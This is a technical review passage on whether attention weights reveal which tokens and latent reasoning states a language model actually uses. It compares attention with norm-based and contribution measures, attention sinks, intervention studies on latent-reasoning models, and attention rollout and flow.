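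In one example, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had to find a football player's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances in the text (27, 21 and 25), while the average over heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token. Across the test sets, plain averaging did quite poorly for this model. The learned scores did about as well as a method that runs at least 32 new ablations for every response.

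The useful heads were mostly in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini, but were spread more evenly in Llama 3.1 8B and a distilled DeepSeek R1 model. For a given model, however, coefficients learned on general data worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself. Attention can therefore be informative about what a model uses, but researchers have to establish this for each model through interventions.

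The R1 model is the most relevant here because Cohen-Wang and colleagues also scored the sentences and tokens of its written reasoning. The learned scores again predicted the effects of removing them better than average attention did. But a high score doesn't show that altering a step would change the answer accordingly, because removing a sentence is different from changing its content.

Interventions also need checking. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the 2019 debate with moving researchers from looking at attention to disabling heads. But *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), which tests this practice on GPT-2 small, warns that neither a drop in performance nor the lack of one is enough to support a causal claim. Disabling the head must have a larger effect than disabling either random heads or other heads in the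 same layer, and both comparisons must use data not used to choose the head. The same standard would suit a study that fits head coefficients to CODI's six latent states, with the question's tokens as the comparison.

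## Does high attention mean that a token's content was used?

A head can give a token most of its attention and copy almost nothing from it if the token's value vector is short, as with "Tom" in the "Tom is a" example. Suppose an attention sink has a weight of 0.90 and a value vector of length 0.1, while a latent state has a weight of 0.04 and a value vector of length 5. The sink adds a vector of length 0.09 and the latent state adds one of length 0.20, but a list of top-attended tokens would put the sink first.

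Measures that include the value vector are usually better than attention weights at predicting which tokens a model needs. But they describe what a head copies, and an answer may not depend on all of it. Some models that reason about images attend more to empty latent states than to their own latent states, and answer about equally well with either.

### The length of what a head copies

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) uses norm-based analysis, which ranks tokens by the norm, or length, of the vector $a_{i,j}f(x_j)$ that each one adds. Here $f(x_j)=v_jW_O$ is the value vector multiplied by the output matrix.

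They tried norm-based analysis on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Clark and colleagues had earlier found that BERT gives a great deal of attention to the separator token, which marks where a piece of text ends, but that changing the amount hardly affected BERT's predictions. Norm-based analysis explains why. The more attention a head gave the separator, the shorter the separator's vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

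Common words also had shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), while attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). Most of the difference between what BERT copies from "the" and from a rare noun would therefore not show up in attention weights alone.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a model to translate German into English, then tested how well attention weights and vector lengths identified the German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate against human judgements was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. Vector lengths gave fewer errors, but the choice of layer made a much larger difference. The researchers did not change the identified words to see whether the translation changed too, so agreement with human judgements shows only that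 a measure selects plausible words.

### Adding direction

Length says nothing about direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how much of the output each token's vector accounts for:

$$c_{i,j}=\frac{o_i\cdot a_{i,j}f(x_j)}{\|o_i\|^2}=a_{i,j}\times\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|}\times\cos\big(o_i,f(x_j)\big)$$

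Here $o_i$ is the output, and the cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Like attention weights, contribution weights sum to 1, but a token whose vector points against the output gets a negative weight. In most of their tests, $o_i$ is the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so a head that barely affects the layer's output has low weights for all tokens.

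For the "Tom is a" example, leaving out the output matrix, the three measures give:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of added vector | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| is | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| a | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

A token with a contribution weight near zero can still affect the output. Suppose a latent state adds (0.2, 0) and a question token adds (−0.2, 0.3). The output is (0, 0.3), so the latent state has a contribution weight of 0 and the question token has a weight of 1. Without the latent state, the output would be (−0.2, 0.3), because nothing would cancel the question token's −0.2. Contribution weights describe how an output is made up, which is different from how it would change if a token changed.

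### Do contribution weights find the tokens a model needs?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In each head, they scored every token by its average contribution to later positions. They set the value vectors of the top-scoring tokens to zero and recorded how much perplexity rose. In a second test, they did the same to the lowest-scoring tokens. If the measure is good, perplexity should rise a lot in the first test and little in the second.

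The researchers compared contribution weights with attention weights and with two measures that use vector length. On GSM8K problems, contribution weights did best and attention weights did worst for every model and removal rate. Adding direction improved the ranking more than adding length did. Llama 3.1 8B also kept its accuracy on tasks such as MMLU and BoolQ at higher removal rates when they chose the tokens by contribution weight.

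These tests left the attention sinks in place. When the researchers allowed sinks to be removed too, attention weights ranked them near the top, and removing them made the models collapse at once. Under the logic of the first test, this would count in favour of attention weights, because removing the tokens they ranked highest did the most damage. Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat the collapse as a distortion, which is reasonable if the aim is to find tokens with useful content. Contribution weights are therefore better at finding content, but they can rank a sink low even though the model needs it.

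The researchers also measured how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explains in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Factors multiplied together | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 7.9% | 44.9% |
| Attention weight and length | 15.7% | 57.9% |
| Attention weight and direction | 61.1% | 83.4% |
| Length and direction, without attention | 72.5% | 2.1% |

The contribution weight is the product of all three factors, so together they would explain all of its variation. For the first token, the attention weight alone is almost useless as a guide to contribution. For other tokens, it explains a little under half of the variation in contribution, so a large weight on a reasoning step is some evidence that the head copies from that step.

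These figures come from ordinary text, and latent states might behave differently. Researchers would have to measure the value vectors of latent states directly, because layer normalisation makes the length of a latent state a poor guide to the length of its value vector. Suleymanzade and colleagues compared MUX with CODI using attention figures that leave out value vectors, so MUX's higher lift doesn't establish that its heads copy more from latent states.

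The correction for the first token is large. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the first token received 63% of the attention on average but accounted for only 24% of the contribution. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 71% and 14%. The paper gives the same 71% and 14% for a 3-billion-parameter model, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

### What a nearly empty sink does

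Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, so the small amount that heads copy from the sink has a function.

The attention sink may help cancel noise. An attention head that finds no good match still gives small weights to many tokens. Those tokens' value vectors point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.2, so their small contributions add up to a drift in a shared direction. The sink's value vector points slightly the other way, with a cosine of about −0.2, and offsets some of the drift.

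This also means that a head doesn't get its shortest output by putting all its attention on the sink. Their approximation for the length of the output is

$$\|o\|\approx\sqrt{\alpha^2s^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma+(1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the sink's attention weight, $s$ is the length of its value vector, $\kappa$ is the typical length of what the head copies from other tokens, and $\gamma$ is the dot product between the two. With $s=0.3$, $\kappa=1$ and a cosine of −0.2 (so $\gamma=-0.06$), the output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.88, where its length is 0.27. At a weight of 1, the length is 0.30.

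The rise in perplexity may be too small to matter on many tasks, since a similar change did little harm in the tests by Fu and colleagues. Neither result is evidence that the sink holds information about the text, because a constant vector can cancel a drift just as well.

The attention weight on a sink can matter even when the sink's value vector doesn't. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention map. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head can do almost nothing by attending to it. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, which the head adds to every position that attends to the sink. The paper reports both kinds in DINOv2, an image model. The no-op sinks were mostly in early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while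 the broadcast sinks were mostly in deeper layers.

Fesser and colleagues then intervened on pretrained image models and measured how the last layer's representations changed. Zeroing a no-op sink's value vector had little effect, but removing the attention to it was disruptive, presumably because the weight then went to tokens with longer value vectors. For broadcast sinks, zeroing the value vector was disruptive too. Similar tests would help with latent states. If blocking attention to a state changes the answer but zeroing its value vectors does not, the model probably needs the position as a place to put attention rather than for its content.

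Two other papers support parts of this account. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that disabling sinks by zeroing the dominant coordinate of their keys lowered performance on two audio-visual benchmarks. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. A marker placed after the question could collect information about the question and act as a broadcast sink, so high attention to the marker is ambiguous until someone examines its value vector.

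### Empty latent states that attract more attention

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with interventions on the same models. It studies four methods for training vision-language models to reason in latent states: LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. The model receives a question about an image and produces a short block of latent states, typically 6 to 12, before it answers. Training pulls these states towards oracle states, which the methods derive from a helper image, usually a crop of the part of the picture that the question is about.

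The researchers replaced the model's own latent states with four alternatives that couldn't help it answer: states computed from a crop of an unrelated image, zeros, random noise, and no latent states. They also tried the oracle states. For three of the models, they measured the share of attention that the answer tokens gave to the latent positions, averaged over heads and layers. The accuracy figures below are for VisCoT, a set of questions about images, each with a marked region that contains the answer.

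| Model | Attention to own states | Attention to oracle states | Attention to zeros | Accuracy, own | Accuracy, oracle | Accuracy, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanteRn | 0.24% | 0.34% | 1.43% | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| LVR | 1.84% | 2.03% | 2.84% | 73% | 77% | 76% |
| Monet | 1.14% | 0.82% | 1.58% | 83% | 86% | 85% |

All three models gave more attention to zeros than to their own latent states, and LanteRn gave six times as much. If attention measured use, LanteRn would be using zeros far more than the latent states it had learned to produce. Monet gave its oracle states less attention than its own, even though the oracle states contained relevant information.

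The reason for the extra attention isn't clear. In LanteRn, most of the increase was in the first quarter of the layers, where the share rose from 0.02% to 2.52%. Positions that all receive the same meaningless input may act as sinks, and measuring their value vectors would help test this.

All the shares are small, partly because the image takes up so many tokens. Eight latent states in a context of 1,000 tokens would get 0.8% under uniform attention, so a share of 1.14% could be above or below the uniform level, depending on the context length. Comparing own states with zeros avoids this problem if the number of states stays the same. Viveiros and colleagues warn that attention weights don't show whether the states contribute useful information, and they base their conclusion on the interventions.

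A model counted as relying on its own latent states only if it did significantly better with them than with every uninformative replacement. None of the six model versions tested met this standard on any of the three benchmarks. Some replacements did lower accuracy. For ILVR on VisCoT, replacing the latent states with zeros significantly lowered accuracy, by 2.9 percentage points, but using states from an unrelated image raised it by 1.3 points. An earlier training stage of Monet fell from 76% to 41% with zeros but scored 78% with no latent states at all. Since that model didn't need the content of its latent states, the zeros themselves seem to have disrupted it.

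This is a strict standard, and failing it doesn't prove that the latent states have no effect. Two of the benchmarks have only 265 and 191 questions, so they could detect only fairly large differences. The VisCoT comparison is more convincing because it uses 3,000 questions. Even there, individual answers could change without affecting accuracy if as many became wrong as became right.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) independently got similar results in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*. When they replaced every latent state in Monet with the same fixed vector, accuracy rose by 0.5% on one benchmark and fell by 1.0% and 0.7% on two others. In another model, Mirage, replacing the latent states with noise of the same mean and spread made almost no difference. The one exception was a version of Mirage that began repeating itself when its latent states were close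 to zero.

They conclude that the models don't meaningfully attend to their latent states, but their interventions tested whether the answers depended on the states, not how much attention the states received. This is the reverse of the usual mistake, which is to infer from high attention that a token's content was used. Viveiros and colleagues found that Monet does attend to its latent states, yet it answers about as well without them.

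### Training a model to need its latent states

Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. A crop contains only information already in the full picture, so training does little to make the model use latent states derived from the crop. To check this, they trained LanteRn again with placeholder tokens instead of latent states. It reached 79% on held-out questions, the same as the version with oracle states.

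They then tested the model on tasks that required the latent states. In one experiment, they covered the relevant part of each picture but left the helper image intact, so that only the oracle states contained the information needed. In another, they created puzzles with shapes like Tetris pieces. The model is given shape A, a rotated copy of it called B, and a different shape called C. It has to apply the same rotation to C and choose the result from four options. The helper image demonstrates the rotation.

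| Latent states at test time | Ordinary pictures | Covered pictures | Shape rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle states | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| Model's own states | – | – | 33% |
| States from an unrelated helper image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| Trained with placeholders instead | 79% | 59% | 34% |

The content of the latent states made no difference with ordinary pictures. But when the pictures were covered, replacing the oracle states lowered accuracy by 14 to 16 points, and accuracy on the rotation task fell to about the 25% expected from guessing. LanteRn's design therefore allows it to learn to depend on the content of latent states.

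However, the retrained model depends on states that the researchers supplied. When it had to produce its own states for the rotation task, it scored 33%, no better than the version trained with placeholders. Its states were almost identical from one puzzle to the next (average cosine similarity 0.98) and no closer to the matching oracle states than chance. Dependence may also be especially easy to create with the rotation task, because the helper image appears to show C after the rotation, so the oracle states nearly contain the answer.

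Viveiros and colleagues measured attention only in the original models. Measuring it in the retrained ones would be a good next step, because it would allow a comparison, within the same design, between a model that depends on its latent states and one that doesn't. If the retrained model still gave its oracle states only 0.3% of its attention, a low share could hardly count as evidence of a bypass.

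### Suppressing the most attended tokens in image generators

Researchers have also directly tested the role of highly attended tokens by suppressing them. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) did this in Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images from text. A diffusion transformer starts with random noise and refines the whole image over many steps, without a causal mask. At each step, Wu and Summa found the token that received the most attention in each head of a middle layer and reduced its attention weight to almost zero. This token had received about 9.5% of the attention on average. Nearly all the suppressed tokens came from the text prompt.

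They generated images for 553 prompts with and without the intervention, using the same random starting noise each time. The intervention changed an automatic score for how well the image matches the prompt by −0.0005, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007. Scores from a model that predicts human preferences didn't change significantly either. Suppressing the top token in three layers at once gave similar results, as did a smaller test on another image generator, SDXL.

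Suppressing the most attended token did change the images. They scored 0.347 on a measure of visual difference from the original, compared with 0.053 after suppressing a random token. Wu and Summa conclude that highly attended tokens affect how the image develops but aren't necessary for matching the prompt.

The comparison with random tokens is limited because both conditions suppress the same number of tokens but remove very different amounts of attention. The model's sequence has more than 4,000 tokens, so a random one receives less than 0.03% of the attention on average. Suppressing a heavily attended token also shifts much more weight onto the remaining tokens than suppressing a random one does, and this alone could change the image. Wu and Summa also tested replacing value vectors while leaving the attention weights unchanged, and again found no loss in how well images matched the prompts.

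The result also depends on the number of suppressed tokens. At 10 tokens, the predicted preference score fell significantly more than with random tokens, and at 50 the gap was larger. The match with the prompt stayed about the same throughout. Automatic scores may miss small errors, such as a wrong colour on one object, so the safer conclusion is that the suppressed tokens weren't needed for a broad match.

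Whether the model "used" these tokens therefore depends on which outcome is measured. They affected the details of the picture but had little effect on whether it showed what the prompt asked for. Similarly, a latent state in a reasoning model could change the wording of a response but not the final answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, removed attention sinks from two types of image generator. In FLUX.1, a diffusion model, removing three common sinks lowered a score for following the prompt only from 67.1 to 64.8. Infinity-2B builds an image in stages from coarse to fine, with a causal mask, and its first image token was among the five strongest sinks in every head measured. Removing that token from an early stage onwards cut the same score from 64.6 to 11.4, but starting the removal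 three stages later lowered it only to 62.9.

The first token in Infinity-2B represents the whole image at the coarsest scale, so the early stages probably depend on its content. By the later stages, other tokens may contain that information. The large drop shows that a heavily attended token can be essential early in a computation and almost dispensable a few steps later. But a sink that represents the whole image is unusual, so the drop isn't evidence that sinks in general carry content.

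## Can an answer depend on a reasoning state it barely attends to?

It can, in at least four ways:

- The state's attention weight is small but its value vector is long, so a head still copies a lot from it.
- One head gives the state a large weight, and averaging over all heads hides it.
- Another position copies the state's content first, and the answer position attends to that position instead.
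- The state's content changes the query at the answer position, and the query determines which other token a head attends to.

Contribution weights reveal the long value vector, and examining each head separately reveals the hidden head. Copying through another position and changing the query are harder to detect, because in those cases the answer may depend on a state that every head at the answer position gives little weight.

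### Results that other positions pass on

The small CODI model that Liang and Pan trained illustrates copying through other positions. On their two-step arithmetic task, the answer combines an intermediate result, $s_2$, with the last input, $x_3$. Accuracy fell to 3.8% when they blocked attention from the answer position to the six latent states and the two markers around them.

They then tested each of these eight positions in two ways. In the leave-one-in test, they kept one position open and blocked the other seven. In the swap test, they took two problems with the same $x_3$ but different intermediate results, such as 3, 4, 5 (where $s_2$ is 13 and the answer is 16) and 2, 4, 5 (where $s_2$ is 9 and the answer is 46). They replaced the vector at one position in the first problem with the vector from the second, and counted how often the model gave the second problem's answer.

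| Position | Accuracy with only this position open | Answers that flip after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Latent state 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Latent state 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Latent state 3 | 94% | – |
| Latent state 4 | 80% | – |
| Latent state 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Latent state 6 | 28% | 0% |
| Closing marker | 4% | 0% |

Changing the content of the opening marker changes nine answers in ten, even though the answer position gets almost nothing useful from the marker directly. The content probably reaches the answer position through the latent states, because CODI turns the last-layer vector at the marker into the first latent state. The answer could therefore depend on the marker even if a list of top-attended tokens left it out.

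The later latent states have the opposite mismatch. The fourth supports 80% accuracy by itself, but patching it did not repair the answer. The researchers gave the model a wrong $x_2$, then copied in vectors from a correct run. This restored all the accuracy at the opening marker, around 80% at the first latent state and around 70% at the second in the earlier layers, but none at later states. Redundancy would explain this, because several states hold $s_2$ and the answer position can still read the wrong value from the earlier ones after a later state is patched.

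Liang and Pan don't report how much the answer position attends to the latent states, so their experiment doesn't establish that this attention was small.

### What changes with more steps

When the task has a third step and a fourth input, the model usually forms both intermediate results. The first appears in the early latent states, and the second is clearest at the closing marker. When the researchers corrupted $x_3$, patching worked best at that marker, which had played almost no part in the two-step task. An attention measurement that counts only the six latent states would leave the marker out. This pattern held for most random seeds and small architectures, but in some runs only the later result could be decoded.

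In problems with four or more steps, probes no longer find the whole chain in the latent states, only the last intermediate result or sometimes the last two. In a five-step problem, for example, $s_4$ appears in the early latent states and $s_5$ near the end. The same pattern holds up to 31 steps, and varying the number of latent states between 1 and 20 doesn't reliably produce a longer chain.

The reason seems to be that the task makes much of the information about earlier inputs unnecessary. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results. Any multiplier that shares a factor with 50 merges states in this way, and 29 of the 49 possible multipliers do. In a long problem, the average number of steps after the last such merge is about 0.7, so the answer depends mostly on a few recent inputs and a coarse summary of the rest.

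A prime modulus removes this option because no multiplier merges states. With a modulus of 41, the latent states lost their readable intermediate results even on two-step problems. The researchers also compared accuracy over problems of up to 32 inputs:

| Modulus | Written reasoning | CODI | No intermediate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 48 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
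| 50 | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

In all the longer problems with a modulus of 50, a head at the answer position kept attending strongly to the last input. The attention pattern therefore changed little while the latent states went from holding every intermediate result to holding one or two.

The pattern also appears without modular arithmetic. Liang and Pan replaced it with eight fixed lookup tables, each mapping 50 possible states to new ones. In two-step problems, patching the latent states repaired an error in the first table, while patching the answer position was the main way to repair an error in the last. These models are tiny and the tasks are artificial, so a larger CODI model may split the computation differently between the latent states and the answer position on GSM8K.

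### Content that redirects attention

A state can also affect an answer by changing where a later head attends. Suppose a head copies a vector $u$ from a latent state to the answer position. In a later layer, this changes the score that another head gives to token $j$ by

$$\Delta s_j=\frac{(uW_Q)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $W_Q$ is the later head's query matrix and $k_j$ is the token's key. (This ignores layer normalisation and the feed-forward blocks.) A modest change in the scores can move most of the weight from one token to another. The later head then copies from the chosen token, and its attention weights give no sign of the latent state that determined the choice.

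*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this effect of queries in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model received a list of items followed by a request, such as to find the fruit. At the last token, some heads in the middle layers attended mostly to the one fruit in the list. The researchers saved the queries of 79 heads, under 2% of the total, and inserted them into a run with a different list and a request for a vehicle. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list, and the model chose it in 86% of cases. Swapping the queries of 79 random heads never had this effect.

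The swap still worked 80% of the time when the first list had no fruit, so the queries hold the criterion rather than a particular answer. The model also needs these heads. When Sharma and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the start token, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they did the same to random heads. The chosen item would rank highest by attention weight in such a head, although the word "fruit" in the request determined the choice.

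The order of the prompt matters because, when the request comes before the list, the model can check each item while processing it and store a flag in that item's vector. The answer then depends on the request through information already in the item vectors. The researchers tested this by planting a flag on an item that satisfied neither of the experiment's two requests. The model consistently chose the flagged item when they transferred the request's context in the early to middle layers.

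In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem with their earlier attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's internal features influence one another. Those graphs treated attention weights as fixed. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connected the "B" in the options directly to the answer "B". It explained the answer only by the model's attention to "B" and left out how the model selected the right option.

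Their newer method splits each attention score into products of features in the query and features in the key. They used it on the question of whether a banana is yellow. Some heads respond to a match between the colour and the fruit, and others to a mismatch. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed where they attended and flipped the answer from yes to no. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the scores another way in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, and note that tools for explaining why a model attends to a token are still lacking.

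### Copying the answer to a ProsQA question

The same mechanism could also explain the top-ten lists Cui and colleagues made for "Is Eva a boompus or gerpus?". A head that copies the name must attend to the question, but the latent states may have determined which name it copies.

Coconut writes "Eva is a" before the name, so it has to choose between the names when it predicts the token after "a". Suppose the latent states hold the result that Eva is a gerpus. The model could use it as follows, with invented numbers:

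1. In an early layer, a head at "a" gives the latent states a weight of 0.03 and copies their result.
2. In a later layer, the new information changes the query, so the score for "gerpus" in the question is 4 points above the score for "boompus".
3. Since $e^4\approx 55$, "gerpus" gets about 98% of the weight that the two names share. The head copies "ger" from there.

Without the latent states, the two names might have had equal scores. The later head's top-ten list would contain only question tokens, even though an attention weight of 0.03 in the earlier head determined the answer.

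A head can complete the name with "p" and "us" by finding the earlier "ger" in the question and copying the token after it. Kamath and colleagues traced this kind of copying in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which predicts "Sally" when "Aunt" appears again in a passage about Aunt Sally. Some heads add information about "Aunt" to the vector at "Sally", and other heads at the second "Aunt" use it to find the name. When the researchers removed this information from the keys, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. Once Coconut has produced "p", it hardly needs to copy, because all the category names in the example end in "pus".

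The lists for "p" and "us" are therefore almost useless for finding out how the model chose. The list for "ger" is useful only if the weights come from the position before "ger".

A model that bypasses its latent states could produce the same lists. The rules come before the final question, so the vector at the last "gerpus" could already encode that the rules lead from Eva to "gerpus". The answer position would only have to copy that word. The latent states can't have added this information to the vector, because they come after the question.

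The GSM8K example is different because the answer, 18, isn't in the question. The model has to calculate $(16-3-4)\times 2$, either in its latent states or in the layers at the answer position. If it bypassed the latent states, it would need the numbers from the question, so a top-attended list dominated by latent tokens is better evidence here that the model uses them. The format may also contribute to the contrast, because the GSM8K answer comes straight after a marker, while in ProsQA the words "Eva is a" come first, and any of them could collect information from the latent states.

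This argument concerns what the ProsQA list can establish and doesn't show that Coconut uses its latent states on that task. Separate tests suggest that it doesn't use them. Cui and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed without latent states and fell little or not at all when they added noise. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) also concludes that Coconut needs no reasoning tokens for ProsQA. It reports that the most probable candidate at the first latent state is already the model's final answer, which is consistent with the model choosing its answer while processing the question.

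The argument could matter more for other models. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* cites concurrent work in which models trained from scratch to use latent reasoning searched several ProsQA chains in parallel, while fine-tuned models did not. In a model trained from scratch, researchers could block attention to the latent states in the early layers and watch the head that copies the name. If the head then divided its attention between "boompus" and "gerpus", the latent states had probably set its query.

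### Attention rollout and attention flow

Some methods try to follow indirect routes using attention weights alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two of them, attention rollout and attention flow. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer. They then account for the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged, by giving it half of the total weight:

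$$A^{(\ell)}=0.5\,W^{(\ell)}+0.5\,I$$

Here $W^{(\ell)}$ contains the averaged attention weights in layer $\ell$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which links each position to itself.

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together, from the last layer to the first:

$$R=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

This is the same as multiplying the weights along each route from the answer position back to an input token, then adding the products. Attention flow instead treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow between the two positions. Each route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and routes that share a pipe have to share its capacity.

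For example, take a model with two layers and a marker between a latent state and the answer position. In the second layer, the answer position gives the marker a weight of 0.60 and the latent state only 0.02. In the first layer, the marker gives the latent state 0.50. Three routes lead from the answer position to the latent state, with these weights after halving for the residual stream:

| Route | Weights, second layer then first | Rollout | Flow |
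|---|---|---|---|
| Through the marker | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| Directly, in the second layer | 0.01, 0.70 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Directly, in the first layer | 0.50, 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.087 | 0.27 |

Both methods find that the marker provides the main route. The second layer's raw weight of 0.02 would have missed it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small model with six layers and no causal mask. The model had to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets", where "key" determines the verb. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown token and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. They then compared this ranking with those given by raw attention, rollout and flow. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the third layer, the figures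 were −0.11, 0.51 and 0.70.

The gain almost disappeared in DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on a sentiment task, where the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, so none of the three was much use. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises the original evaluation for lacking a benchmark independent of the model, and left attention flow out of its experiments because it was too slow. Doubling the length of a text makes rollout take about four times as much computation and flow about sixteen times as much.

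A causal mask creates a more serious problem for both methods. Abnar and Zuidema warned that the methods would then favour the first tokens, because more positions can attend to them. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a related result, that the context of every token converges exponentially towards the first token as the number of attention layers grows.

An attention sink makes this worse. Suppose every later position gives the first token 60% of its attention in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Rollout halves that to 30% per layer, which leaves $0.7^{12}$, or 1.4%, for all other tokens after 12 layers. It would assign the rest to the first token, even though heads may copy very little from it.

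The equal split between attention and the residual stream is also arbitrary. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimated a separate split for each layer from the model's activations. They compared the result with the measured influence of tokens at each position, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions match. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average distance was 0.09 for their version of rollout and 0.62 for rollout without the residual stream. Rollout with the equal split did about as badly as rollout without the residual stream.

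This is a large improvement, but it applies to each position's average influence over many texts, so it doesn't identify which reasoning states a particular answer depended on. Herasimchyk and colleagues' method also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, where a model may transform a result before passing it on.

Even with the right split, rollout and flow would miss much of the effect a latent state has by changing a query, because they treat the attention weights as given, as the earlier attribution graphs for Claude did. In the example with Eva, they would count the weight of 0.03 on the latent states but not its effect on the later head's selection of "gerpus". To trace a route back through several latent states, researchers would also have to add the feedback links between them, which don't appear in any attention matrix.

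## Do answers attend to the written reasoning they depend on?

Models that reason in text direct a substantial share of their attention to that reasoning when they answer, and changing a conclusion in the reasoning moves the answer towards the new conclusion. The link between attention and influence is much weaker for individual steps. Bogdan and colleagues measured both on the same reasoning and found that sentences that received more attention from selected heads tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

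### What changes when the reasoning is text

Researchers can edit written reasoning. In the grass problem, they can change the 3 in "12/4=3" to a 5, delete the line, or stop the model there and sample a new continuation. They can't easily make such a precise edit to a latent state, because they don't know which vector would mean "five cuts a year". Resampling a sentence is also a more natural test than adding noise to a vector, because the model might have written the new sentence anyway.

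Written reasoning also has far more tokens than latent reasoning has states. The reasoning that Bogdan and colleagues studied averages 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, while Coconut and CODI use six latent states. Uniform attention over 4,208 tokens would give each one 0.02%, so a list of the ten most-attended tokens isn't a good measure of attention to the reasoning as a whole. Researchers usually add up or average attention over sentences or longer segments.

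A written sentence may also restate something the model has already computed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) describes two idealised cases. In one, the computation behind a step shapes the later reasoning and, through it, the answer. In the other, the model still writes the step, but the earlier context determines the answer. For example, a model that has already computed that John pays $300 may still write "12/4=3". Attention heads may attend to the written step in both cases.

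As a precaution, some studies use only problems that the model can't solve without reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) keeps a problem only if the model fails at least four of five attempts to answer it directly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) drops problems that the model answers correctly without reasoning and those where reasoning raises its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5.

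### Where the answer's attention goes

Zhang and colleagues did not filter problems this way in their study of three distilled R1 models, but they did compare performance with and without reasoning. To suppress reasoning, they inserted a sentence saying that the model had finished thinking. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning raised accuracy by only about 10%. Most correct answers therefore didn't require separate reasoning, although the models could still write out steps in the answer.

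Zhang and colleagues then measured attention in 100 solutions per model and dataset. Averaged over all layers and heads, answer tokens attended even more to other answer tokens than to the reasoning. The start token was still a sink after training on reasoning. The opening and closing markers both received very little attention, and they think these tokens probably separate the segments rather than store a summary. That is plausible, but a token can store information even if it receives little attention. In Liang and Pan's small CODI model, the opening marker affected nine in ten answers through other positions.

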